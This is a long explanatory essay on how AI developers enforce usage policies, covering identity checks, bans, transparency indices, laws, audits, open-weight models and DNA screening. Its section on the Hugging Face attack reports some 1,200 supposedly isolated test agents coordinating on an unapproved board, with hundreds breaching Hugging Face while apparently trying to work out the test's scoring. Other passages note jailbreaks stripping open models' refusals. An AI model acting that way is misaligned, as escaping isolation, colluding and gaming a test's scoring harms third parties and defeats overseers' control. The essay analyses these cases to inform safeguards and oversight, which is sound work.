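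Storing a user's face or passport considerably reduces their privacy, because it links what they tell a chatbot about their illnesses, marriage or unpublished work to their legal name. If the records leak, users can't change their faces as they would a password. Some people have no suitable document, and others, such as dissidents, have good reason not to give one to an American company. Turning all these people away would do a lot of harm and only inconvenience a few attackers.

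An identity check would also let many attackers through, because a document can prove identity but not intent. Van Rootselaar could presumably have passed a check when she opened her first account. A check would have mattered only for her second account, by showing that she was already banned. A state's intelligence service could supply as many convincing documents as it liked. Nationality is an even cruder test, since it would exclude legitimate users such as a vaccine laboratory in Nairobi and still admit a murderer in Ohio.

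So identity checks are best used narrowly. A developer could ask for documents when a new account resembles one it closed for serious violence or weapons work, or when someone wants access to the few capabilities that could help cause a catastrophe. It would then collect sensitive records from thousands of people rather than hundreds of millions. It would need to keep some record of the people it banned in order to recognise them if they returned, but it could delete the documents of everyone who passed.

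### Warning other developers

Even if one company enforced a ban perfectly, the banned user could still use other companies' models. The operator of the platform behind the chikungunya research turned to more permissive models elsewhere.

Developers share some information. The members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, agreed in 2025 to tell each other about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. This is different from passing on the names of banned users. OpenAI's description of how it bans a person's other OpenAI accounts doesn't mention warning other developers. It isn't publicly known whether companies warn each other privately in the worst cases.

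A shared list of everyone banned by any developer would be a bad idea. Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans in six months, and with such a list, each of those mistakes could have locked someone out of every major model at once. Most bans also have nothing to do with weapons. A short list would be easier to defend. Companies could limit it to people whom investigators, not just a classifier, had linked to serious preparations for mass killing, and require that a successful appeal at one company clear the person at all of them. Some developers would not take part, and nobody can ban a user from an open-weight model that is already on their own computer.

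## Checking that a developer enforces its own policy

Most of what the public knows about how AI developers enforce their bans comes from the developers. OpenAI and Anthropic write the rules, decide who has broken them, choose the sanctions and report on the results. Listed companies also keep their own accounts, but an outside auditor has to check those accounts.

Even an honest developer will tend to overestimate how well it enforces its policy, because its records contain only the violators it caught. It also has reasons not to search too hard for failures. Reviewers cost money, strict safeguards drive away paying customers, and written evidence of a serious failure could turn up in a lawsuit.

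### Who carries the responsibility

Klyman argues that a usage policy shifts responsibility and legal liability from the developer to the user. Meta's Llama licences do this openly by requiring users to indemnify Meta (cover its losses) if a third party brings a claim over how they used the model. Klyman compares this to social media companies blaming toxic content on the people who post it, although the companies' algorithms spread it. He adds that some users can't reasonably bear the responsibility, such as someone in a crisis who asks a model about self-harm.

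OpenAI later used its terms in much this way. In 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT, sued the company. In its response that November, OpenAI pointed out that its terms barred minors from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and barred anyone from using it for self-harm.

Shifting responsibility to the user achieves very little when the harm is mass murder. Somebody who starts an epidemic can't compensate the victims, so their indemnity is worthless. The developer may be the only party to the contract that both wants to prevent the attack and is able to.

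The main reply, which Klyman also makes, is that most users comply even without enforcement, and that companies comply because a breach carries legal risk. This is a plausible expectation, but it hasn't been measured. The ban exists because of people who won't comply, and a hundred users would still break it even if 99.9999% of a hundred million complied.

Klyman also raises the less charitable possibility that some companies publish a policy mainly as public relations, since it costs nothing if they don't invest in enforcing it. Outsiders can't tell such a policy from a serious one unless the developer discloses what it does to enforce it.

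### What developers disclose

Since 2023, researchers at Stanford and other American universities have scored developers on the 100 indicators of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, most of which are questions about whether a company has disclosed a particular fact. Klyman reports that in the first index, all ten companies published the uses they prohibited, but only three disclosed how they enforced the prohibitions, and only two gave users any justification when they enforced them.

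Developers disclosed much more in the 2024 edition. Ten of 14 disclosed at least some high-level details of enforcement, eight disclosed whether users could appeal, and seven disclosed whether they gave users a justification. Part of the improvement came from a change of method, because companies now prepared their own reports and could include information they had never published. Google disclosed in its report that it had taken no enforcement action under its policy on prohibited uses of generative AI. Some users had very likely broken the policy, so Google was presumably blocking requests without sanctioning users, or acting under other rules.

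*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) changed the questions again, dropping those on appeals and justifications and adding one on whether a company published enforcement statistics. Five indicators now concern usage policies. All 13 companies earned the two points for stating who may use their models and for what. The other three indicators cover enforcement methods, enforcement statistics and differences between regions, and the published scores imply that companies earned only 19 of the 39 available points. Anthropic earned all three points, OpenAI, xAI and DeepSeek earned one each, and Meta earned none.

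OpenAI disclosed less about its enforcement in 2025 than in 2024. Its 2024 disclosure drew on the GPT-4 system card, which described classifiers, human reviewers, warnings, suspensions and bans. The card for o3, the model that Wan and colleagues assessed in 2025, said little except that the model could refuse to use its image tool. OpenAI has since published the fuller April 2026 description of its review process, so the 2025 score is probably out of date.

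The average score across all topics fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, but the two scores aren't directly comparable because only nine of the 100 indicators stayed exactly the same and many became stricter. The scores also depend on how much effort companies put into reporting. Companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high as those whose reports the researchers compiled. Only 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report in 2025, down from 74% the year before, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's summary page.

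The Future of Life Institute's later *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades safety more broadly. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh, while Meta rose from sixth to fourth. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral all received failing grades. These grades combine many aspects of safety, so they can't replace a measurement of enforcement.

### Grok and the rule that xAI didn't enforce

xAI's usage policy banned pornographic depictions of real people and the sexualisation of children. In late December 2025, users of the social network X, which belongs to xAI, found that Grok would edit photographs of women and girls to undress them or put them in bikinis. The chatbot posted the results in public replies. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, extrapolated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days, including some 23,000 that appeared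 to show children. Not every image in that count was pornographic, so some may have complied with the letter of the policy, but the images of children plainly did not.

Elon Musk, who runs xAI, warned that people who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it. That put the responsibility on users while the company's model was still producing the images. On 9 January 2026 xAI limited the image feature on X to paying subscribers, which reduced the abuse but did not stop it. Several days later it announced that it had blocked Grok on X from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Regulators in Britain, the European Union and California opened investigations.

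This was about as easy as enforcement gets, because the rule was clear, the violations were obvious, and the same company owned the model and the platform. Weeks earlier, xAI had earned three of the five points for disclosure about its usage policy, the same as OpenAI, so adequate disclosure doesn't guarantee that a company enforces its rules.

Outsiders noticed the failure because Grok posted the images in public, where journalists and researchers could count them. Any help with a weapon would be in private conversations, so if a model gave dangerous answers for several weeks, the public might learn about it only from the company, a leak or an attack.

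### What an assessor should ask for

To judge whether a ban works, an assessor needs figures on outcomes as well as a description of the process. The table lists six such figures and shows how much of each one developers have made public.

| Measure | What it would reveal | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| Recall on a hidden test set | The share of violations that safeguards catch | OpenAI's results on its own test sets; one separate test of refusals by SecureBio |
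| False positives | How much legitimate work the safeguards block | Figures from OpenAI and Anthropic, mostly averages |
| Time from violation to ban | How much help violators get before they lose access | A few case histories, no regular figures |
| Share of traffic monitored | Where a violator could avoid detection | Statements about particular products, no company-wide figure |
| Repeat offenders | Whether bans keep people out | Individual cases, no regular figures |
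| Results of outside tests | Whether other people agree with the developer | Summaries, mostly in system cards |

Anthropic's half-yearly count of banned accounts isn't in the table because it answers none of these questions.

The test set has to stay hidden because a developer can train its safeguards on questions it has seen. It also has to be large enough to support a confident estimate. If the safeguards catch all of 300 hidden violations, the assessor can be about 95% confident that they catch at least 99% of similar violations, since safeguards that catch exactly 99% would catch all 300 only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The result holds only for violations like those in the test, so an assessor who uses simple questions doesn't learn whether the safeguards would stop a patient expert.

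Recall on real traffic is harder to measure because nobody knows how many violations the developer missed. Reading unflagged conversations at random is hopeless if only one in ten million is a violation. Ecologists who count fish in a lake have a similar problem, and their method would help here. Suppose that the developer's system finds 80 violating accounts, and that an outside investigator, working separately from the same records, finds 50. If 40 accounts appear on both lists, the developer's system caught 40 of the investigator's 50, so its recall is about 80%. The estimated total is

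80 × 50 ÷ 40 = 100 accounts

The true recall is probably lower, because the most careful violators are likely to escape both searches.

Time to a ban has a similar problem, because an average taken from the developer's records leaves out violators the developer never caught. An assessor could avoid this by staging violations on test accounts, with senior managers' agreement but without warning the reviewers, and seeing which accounts the company closes. The most useful figure would be the number of substantive answers each account received before it was closed, because an attacker needs answers and can get many in a day by working fast. The assessor could then try to return under new names to measure how well the company recognises repeat offenders.

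Even if a developer monitors 99% of its traffic, a violator can choose the other 1%, for instance by getting access through a customer with zero data retention. The developer should therefore break down the share of traffic it monitors by app, API, cloud platform and type of contract.

An overall recall figure would give attackers very little to work with. Exact thresholds would help them, but a company could give such details to a regulator in confidence. Wan and colleagues found that eight of the 13 companies, including Anthropic and Google, already disclose how they protect their models' weights from theft, which is a more sensitive subject. Only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published evaluations of how well their safeguards work, and none released the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat those evaluations.

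### Duties to publish

Several laws require developers to disclose their rules, which is a much lighter obligation than enforcing them. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to give their acceptable use policies to companies that build products on the models and to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models. Klyman notes that the act doesn't require developers to enforce the policies or to restrict any particular use.

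The EU's Digital Services Act requires more useful information. The services it covers must publish figures on their moderation, including indicators of how accurate their automated tools are. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* describes automated detection, user reports and action against accounts, with the numbers in separate templates. This is close to what an assessor needs, but the report covers only some features of Claude.ai.

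Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers of the most advanced models to publish a report with each new model that states its intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and describe how much outside evaluators were involved. The law's threshold for catastrophic risk is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

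SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Misuse counts as an incident only if it has already caused harm, so a developer that catches somebody designing a pathogen and closes the account appears to have nothing to report. But the state would learn more about enforcement from a near miss like that than from almost anything else.

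New York's RAISE Act follows a similar model from 1 January 2027. Large developers will have to publish their safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours, though the shorter deadline helps only if they notice the incident. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

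### Duties to enforce

China places the most direct duty on developers to enforce. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services, adopted in July 2023, require providers to act against users who engage in illegal activities by warning them, limiting their access to functions, or suspending or ending the service. Providers must also keep records and report these users to the authorities. A Chinese developer that did nothing about a user it knew was making a bomb would be breaking the law, whatever its own policy said.

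Klyman writes that China has had some success forcing developers to censor their models' outputs, which suggests that a legal duty can change how companies behave. But the official guidance of February 2024 lists 31 risks that developers must guard against, including subverting state power, so the controls that could block help with a poisoning also censor dissidents. The public learns little about how these controls work. In the 2025 transparency index, DeepSeek and Alibaba both scored zero on monitoring after release, although Wan and colleagues caution that Chinese companies may report to their government in ways that the index doesn't capture.

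The EU instead requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to reduce the risk itself. Under the AI Act, they must test their models against attack, assess and mitigate "systemic" risks, and report serious incidents. A Code of Practice explains how to comply. It lists CBRN weapons and cyberattacks among the risks to address, and its examples of safeguards include filtering inputs and outputs, training models to refuse, and limiting access to vetted users. Under the Code, safeguards should also withstand jailbreaks.

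A company can choose not to sign the code, but it must then show in some other way that it complies with the act. By December 2025 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Mistral, OpenAI and Writer had signed in full and xAI in part, according to Wan and colleagues. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta had not signed. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

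A fine of 3% is large enough to matter to any of these companies, so the threat of one may become the strongest outside pressure on safeguards. But the act doesn't require a developer to ban anyone. A company could comply with strong refusals and good classifiers while doing little about the people who keep trying to get past them. Much of what a company tells the AI Office is confidential, since the code only encourages signatories to consider making their documentation public.

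California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to comply with it. The law also forbids materially false statements about that compliance. If a company promises in its framework to monitor accounts for weapons work and doesn't do it, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Bad publicity would hurt a company the size of Anthropic or OpenAI far more than the fine.

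The weakness is that the developer decides what to promise. Anthropic has one framework for complying with SB 53 and similar laws, and a separate, voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy that may go further. Whether California can punish the company for dropping a safeguard may therefore depend on which document contains it. The usage policy is a third document, and failing to enforce one of its clauses doesn't by itself violate SB 53. A cautious lawyer would advise a company to keep its binding framework vague, and the company has little legal reason to reject that advice.

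SB 53 protects some of the people most likely to know when a developer breaks its own policy. Employees who assess or manage catastrophic risks can report a serious danger or a violation to the attorney general or a federal authority without retaliation. The law doesn't protect employees who tell a journalist, although journalists revealed both the requests to ChatGPT for weapons recipes and the internal debate over the Tumbler Ridge shooter. Anthropic also has an anonymous internal channel for reporting violations of its Responsible Scaling Policy, but its usefulness depends on whether the person who reads the reports is willing to act on them.

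### Auditors and outside evaluators

SB 53 has a weakness when nobody outside the company checks its claims. Audits address this, and Illinois has passed a law on them. An audit compares what a company did with what it promised, whereas an evaluation tests the model or its safeguards directly. A company that promises little can pass an audit easily, so an auditor of usage policies should also have to report the six measures in the table, even if the company promised no targets.

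Most outside checking so far has consisted of evaluations. Anthropic says the organisations that have tested its models include the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a risk report, which independent outsiders may review. It also has an international certification for how it manages AI. The certificate is evidence of orderly procedures, but a company that follows them can still miss someone who breaks its rules.

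These tests probably reveal little about account monitoring. Anthropic says that eligible outside evaluators use its API with zero data retention, so that it doesn't store what they produce. This is sensible when testers may be generating dangerous text, but it means they can't find out whether the company would have noticed a suspicious pattern over several weeks and closed the account. Testing that requires a separate exercise with ordinary accounts and stored records.

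In the 2025 index, only five of 13 companies named the outside parties they hired to evaluate risks. Google, Meta and xAI were among those that didn't. A hired evaluator also has a reason to soften its criticism, because the developer decides whether to hire it again.

In September 2026, Dario Amodei promised to let third-party evaluators work inside Anthropic, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI, the news agency ANI reported. Evaluators inside a company could in principle see the cases that reviewers dismissed, the accounts that came back after a ban and the customers whose traffic nobody monitors. This would be an improvement if the evaluators could choose what to examine and could publish their conclusions without the company's approval.

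### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on AI safety. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. It is voluntary and has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". He said he would appoint someone to oversee it, and on 4 October he named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force".

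An external auditor could help a lot here, because a competent outsider would have found xAI's failure with Grok in an afternoon. But the accord doesn't bind DeepSeek or Mistral, the two other companies that the Future of Life Institute gave failing grades in the summer, and a company that signed it can ignore its auditor without breaking any law.

Earlier voluntary promises suggest that companies may disclose little about enforcement unless outsiders press them. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made commitments to the Biden White House that included protecting their models' weights. By the end of 2024, 11 of them had published nothing about how they were doing so, according to research that Wan and colleagues cite. Some companies disclosed their measures for the first time in 2025, in response to a specific question for the transparency index, which scores companies publicly. Nobody has yet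 put the same pressure on companies to disclose how quickly they ban someone who is working on a weapon.

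## Harms that enforcement cannot reach

However quickly a developer bans people who use its models to make weapons, it can act only on requests that reach its own servers, and its sanctions matter only to people who mind losing access. Some of the worst possible misuse would happen outside those servers, and some harm can occur without any misuse.

### Models on the user's own computer

When people run an open-weight model on their own computers, the developer receives no requests to classify and has no accounts to monitor or ban. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study from the UK AI Security Institute, points out that copies keep circulating after release, so the developer can't withdraw the model or repair flaws found later in its safeguards.

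An open model's trained refusals come with the downloaded files, but people who hold the files can often remove the refusals easily. AISI tested two leading open models of 2026, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, and found that their safeguards posed little obstacle. V4-Pro declined a few hacking tasks, but the testers got past these refusals with very little effort. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking and dual-use biology tasks that SaferAI, a non-profit, gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) warns in its assessment of GLM-5.2 that people who host an open model themselves can get round its safeguards however well it resists jailbreaks.

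Better enforcement would somewhat reduce misuse by people who access open models through a hosting company. Many people need a host because the largest open models require expensive hardware. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, puts the files for Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July, at 1.56 terabytes. A hosting company could run classifiers and close accounts, as OpenAI does. But Klyman found little evidence in 2024 that companies offering other developers' models enforced those developers' policies, and a host with dozens of models would need to apply a different policy to each. A serious attacker could also rent the hardware and run the model without a host monitoring its use.

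### Why a licence may not bind anyone

A developer that can't block uses of its model can only threaten to sue, and that threat may have no legal force. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argue that the usual restrictions depend on a property right that developers probably don't have.

A copyright licence permits something that would otherwise infringe the owner's copyright. Someone who breaks its conditions loses the permission, and the owner can sue, but only if there is a copyright to infringe. The US Copyright Office requires a human author, and Henderson and Lemley think that model weights will usually fail that test, because an automated process sets billions of numbers that nobody chose individually. Even if a court found enough human authorship, it might treat the weights as a functional procedure, which copyright doesn't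 protect. A developer could argue that its weights contain copies of training data it owns, but developers try hard to prevent such copying, and when others sue them over training data they tend to argue that it hardly ever happens.

The developer could sue for breach of contract instead. But some American courts won't enforce a contract that forbids copying what copyright law lets anyone copy. A contract also binds only the people who agreed to it, so if one person downloads a model and passes the files to a friend, the friend isn't bound. Klyman describes a similar argument about licences written specially for AI. According to this argument, the people who accept the licences don't have to enforce the restrictions against later recipients, and the developer can't sue those recipients itself.

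When they wrote their article, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had gone to court to enforce its rules on responsible use, although there were obvious test cases. Almost all licences for open image models prohibit making sexual images of people without their consent. Many people made such images anyway, but San Francisco's city attorney, not a developer, brought the civil case that the article mentions. In 2023, Meta sent takedown notices over unofficial copies of its Llama model, but it gave up as the copies multiplied and recipients began to contest the notices.

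These legal doubts matter most for hosting companies and other businesses, since someone planning mass murder won't care whether a licence is valid. Henderson and Lemley would rather have legislators decide which uses of AI to forbid than leave the decision to private terms. Legislators have largely done so for biological and chemical weapons, and a licence clause adds very little to the long prison sentences that offenders already face.

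### Responsible AI licences and models without restrictions

Some developers hoped to solve the problem with a better licence. In 2018, advocates proposed "responsible AI licences", which list forbidden uses. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2020) presented them as a way to make responsible use "legally enforceable". *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) counted about 40,000 software and model repositories that had adopted such a licence by the end of 2023.

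A year later, much of the same team examined 1.7 million model repositories on Hugging Face for *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025). Almost 650,000 of the repositories had a licence. The paper puts responsible AI licences at 12.1% and ordinary open-source licences at 61.5%. These must be shares of the licensed models, since fewer than 40% of the repositories had any licence, so nearly 80,000 models had use restrictions. That number has grown since the team's earlier study, but the share seems to have fallen, because the earlier study found that it had passed 20% by the end of 2023.

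The team also ran a website where developers could assemble a licence from 10 compulsory clauses and 15 optional ones. Users created 308 licences in 14 months. Clauses on disinformation were among the most popular, and those on activities that risk death or injury were the least popular. McDuff and colleagues suggest that people find it hard to imagine a text model causing such harm. That was a reasonable view of most models in 2024, but as a result these licences often left out the catastrophic cases.

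Their main conclusion is that tools for checking compliance are "severely lacking". Software that scans code can detect that a program contains a licensed model, but it can't detect what people do with the program. The team sees some promise in public complaints, fingerprints that identify copies of a model, and watermarks on its output. These could expose a company that sells a forbidden service, but they would reveal almost nothing about a person who works on a weapon in private, because nobody else sees the output.

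A stricter licence could close part of the enforcement gap. *Open RAIL M Unclear* (Mitchell, 2023), a critique of one of the standard responsible AI licences, argues that a stronger version could clearly bind users and require downstream developers to enforce its terms. That would help against companies that can be identified and located.

Several of the leading open models have no such clauses. DeepSeek restricted the use of its V3 model but released the next one, R1, under the MIT licence, which allows any use. Z.ai chose the same licence for GLM-5.2, according to *GLM-5.2 is an MIT-licensed 1M-context open model aimed at coding agents*. Someone who designed a weapon with GLM-5.2 might break many laws but would not breach its licence. The licence for Z.ai's later GLM-5.3 is close to MIT apart from one clause that applies above $10 billion, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. The research organisation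 Epoch AI lists the weights of GLM-5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, both from 2026, as unrestricted, along with those of gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in August 2025.

### How long a ban keeps a capability scarce

Open models are usually weaker than the best hosted ones, so a ban on a hosted model has some effect until an open model catches up. That delay is the best available estimate of what the ban achieves against someone who can run an open model. Epoch AI's running list of its research, *Open-weight models*, contains several estimates of the delay, and AISI has made one for hacking.

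| Published | Source | Ability compared | How far open models trail |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General | About 3 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General | About 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

Epoch's general figure comes from an index that combines many tests. Since January 2026, the best open models had trailed on that index by an average of eight points, roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

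AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months before it. In a simulated attack on a company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model released almost seven months before it. AISI trusts the second comparison less because it has fewer simulations than short tasks. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months. Price offers little extra protection. One long run of the simulation cost about $85 with the older Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, although V4-Pro also did worse.

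A ban on a new hosted model probably keeps its abilities scarce for about four to seven months. For Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic introduced in April 2026, that would be until between August and November. The real delay may be longer, because Mythos Preview was an unusually large advance and AISI says its own results don't predict whether open models will repeat it. GLM-5.3, whose weights came out in late August, scored as high on Epoch's hacking index as the best closed models had around January or February.

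AISI also warns that its figure can't be used to draw inferences about other abilities. This matters a great deal for biology, where the danger is greatest and the public evidence is thinnest. According to The Next Web, SaferAI judged GLM-5.2 to be only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on biology tasks as well as hacking. But that result comes from one organisation's set of tasks, and a model that does well on them may not be able to help a person succeed in a laboratory. The lag in models' ability to help with pandemic weapons could be a few months or several years.

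Better enforcement can't stop anyone from using an open model, but it might lengthen the time open models take to catch up with closed ones. If rival developers improve their models by training them on Claude's answers, as Anthropic alleges, closing their fraudulent accounts slows them down. It's hard to say by how much, since these companies also have capable researchers.

The developer of an open model has only one real chance to prevent misuse, before it publishes the weights. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Z.ai announced it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Z.ai planned to use the time to test and strengthen its controls, but it released the weights three days early. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction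 with the registration that OpenAI and Anthropic require for their most capable hacking models. Eleven days is enough time to warn people but not to repair much. The delay does at least show that a company committed to open release can decide to hold back a model it considers dangerous.

### Using the delay

A delay of a few months may still be valuable. AISI describes the lag as time to prepare, when defenders with access to the best hosted models can find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar tools without safeguards. Anthropic's Glasswing partners used this time to look for vulnerabilities in their own systems. Defenders get this time again with each new generation of models.

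But fixes help only when they reach users, and attackers can use a published fix to find the flaw. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, at roughly $1,000 per release. Defenders therefore need to deliver updates faster as well as find more flaws.

Defenders can do less against a biological threat in the same time. The first Covid-19 vaccines took a record time of almost eleven months from the publication of the virus's genetic sequence to authorisation. Defenders also wouldn't know which pathogen to prepare for. Half a year is enough to buy masks and tighten checks at DNA suppliers, provided a government takes the warning seriously.

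The other reply is to leave dangerous information out of the training data for open models. Developers already filter training data for other reasons. Klyman notes that OpenAI removed some erotic material from the data for GPT-4 because its usage policies banned such content. The same approach could remove detailed material on dangerous pathogens, and users could not restore that knowledge as easily as they can remove a trained refusal.

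For the 2025 paper *Deep Ignorance*, researchers from EleutherAI, a non-profit that builds open models, AISI and other institutions trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on data from which they had filtered dual-use biology. The filtered models knew much less about dangerous biology, with no measurable loss of unrelated abilities. Their knowledge of it stayed low even after retraining on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times what earlier protections had withstood. However, the models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it.

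Filtering training data is the most promising technical safeguard for open models, but its scope is narrow. The models in the test were small, and a much larger one might work out some of what the filter removed. The method suits biology, where a dangerous procedure depends on specific facts, better than hacking, where attacking software takes much the same knowledge as writing and repairing it, which customers want models to have. It also depends on each developer of a capable open model choosing to filter, even though a competitor might attract more scientists by leaving the biology in.

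### Work divided among services

Someone who uses only hosted models may also escape detection by splitting a dangerous project among several developers. The project would include a good deal of ordinary work, such as translating a paper, analysing figures or comparing suppliers. Each developer would see only some of the requests, and these would have many innocent explanations, so even excellent reviewers could miss the project.

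An invented example shows how much evidence developers lose when a user spreads requests across their services. Suppose that one user in ten million is building a weapon, and that this person makes 12 requests, each of which a weapon-maker is three times as likely to make as an honest user. A developer that saw all 12 could multiply the odds that the user is building a weapon by 3¹², or about 530,000. That would raise the probability to about 5%, which is high enough to justify an investigation. If the person divided the requests evenly among four developers, each could multiply the odds only by 3³, or 27, giving a probability of about 1 in 370,000, which is too low to justify one. As with repeated flags on one account, the calculation assumes that the clues are independent, so it probably overstates how much a developer would learn from seeing all 12.

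Testing has a similar weakness. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt showed in 2024 that people can combine several models to complete harmful tasks that none of the models would complete alone. A developer that tests only its own model can't rule out this kind of misuse, however thorough the test.

Companies could enforce their bans better if they compared what they saw. But to combine weak signals, they would have to pool records on huge numbers of innocent people, which is far more intrusive than sharing a short list of dangerous ones. It seems more reasonable for investigators to ask other companies about a person they already have good grounds to suspect. Even complete cooperation wouldn't cover work done with an open model, which an attacker could run on a private computer and would presumably use for the most incriminating questions. The attacker would eventually have to put the parts of the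 project together, but would do so in a laboratory or workshop that no AI company can see.

### People and groups that a contract does not deter

The threat of losing an account, or even of a police investigation, deters people who expect to have a future. It would not have deterred Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with an apocalyptic creed. In 1995 its members released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo underground and killed more than a dozen people. The cult had money and trained chemists, and it had already tried and failed to spread anthrax.

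Better enforcement can still stop people who are ready to die, as long as it doesn't rely on fear. A refusal or blocked answer withholds help from them as it does from anyone else, and a quick ban interrupts their work. For catastrophic misuse, developers therefore gain more from improving detection than from making sanctions harsher. Refusals and bans are still incomplete protection, since skilled attackers can find jailbreaks and determined ones can open new accounts.

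Usage policies are weaker still against states. A government can hire its own experts, train its own models and issue convincing identity papers. If it is a customer, it may also have negotiated an exemption. Treaties and the fear of retaliation are the main restraints on governments, and they have failed before. The Soviet Union joined the treaty banning biological weapons, then secretly ran the largest programme in history to develop them. Refusing to serve such a government is worthwhile, but it would only slow the programme down.

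Stolen weights are the most worrying case because a thief gets the newest model immediately, without the lag of four to seven months. The files are easy to move. Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, takes up 1.56 terabytes. That would fit on a portable drive, or take about three and a half hours to copy over a connection of one gigabit per second.

Monitoring customers won't prevent someone from stealing the model. The developer has to protect the model's files by limiting which employees can reach them, watching for unusual copying and capping how fast data can leave the servers that hold them. At ten megabits per second, copying a 1.5-terabyte file would take about two weeks, which gives a security team a fair chance to notice. A tight cap seems feasible because a model's answers are mostly text and use little bandwidth, but it wouldn't stop an employee with permission to change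 the cap.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 AI agents carried out a serious attack that no customer had asked for. They broke into Hugging Face's systems while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. An investigation that METR published in August found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that nobody had approved. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring worked.

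OpenAI's usage policy forbids breaching other people's systems, so a customer who ordered this attack would have violated it. But the policy is a contract with customers, and no customer was involved. OpenAI can't break a contract with itself, and it had no account to close. The incident did real damage at Hugging Face that, as far as anyone has reported, nobody wanted. In that respect it is almost the reverse of ChaosGPT, which did no real damage even though its user asked for the end of humanity.

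A usage policy covers only one way a model can cause a catastrophe, which is misuse by someone outside the company. California's definition of catastrophic risk also includes a model that escapes its developer's control. If an AI system threatened humanity by acting on its own, even a perfectly enforced usage policy would be irrelevant. Protection would depend on how the developer had trained the model, whether the test environment was properly sealed and whether somebody was monitoring the model.

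Some of the tools for enforcing usage policies would help here if companies also applied them to themselves. On 20 July, a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face disclosed it, OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible. Account monitoring is meant to detect patterns like hundreds of customer accounts working together against one target. A developer could run the same monitoring on its internal tests, where the privacy objection largely disappears because there are no customers' secrets to protect.

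The same problem can arise with an innocent customer. Anthropic's policy makes users responsible for what their agents do, so the company can close an account whose agent attacks somebody, even if the user asked only for a harmless report. Closing the account stops that agent, but every other customer still has a model that might do the same thing, and only the developer can correct the model.

### Measures at other points

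For biological weapons, the most useful checkpoint outside the AI companies is the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Specialist firms make DNA to a sequence the customer supplies. Vaccine researchers rely on these firms, and so might somebody who wanted to build a virus from its published genetic code. A firm that screens orders compares each sequence with a database of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and checks who the customer is if it finds a match. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group whose members say they represent about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity, has promoted screening since 2009.

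Order screening works whether the attacker got advice from Claude, a stolen model, several services in turn or a library book. The firm examines the material ordered, so it doesn't have to guess from a conversation whether someone is planning an attack or writing a novel. Customers also have to provide a delivery address, which chatbot users don't.

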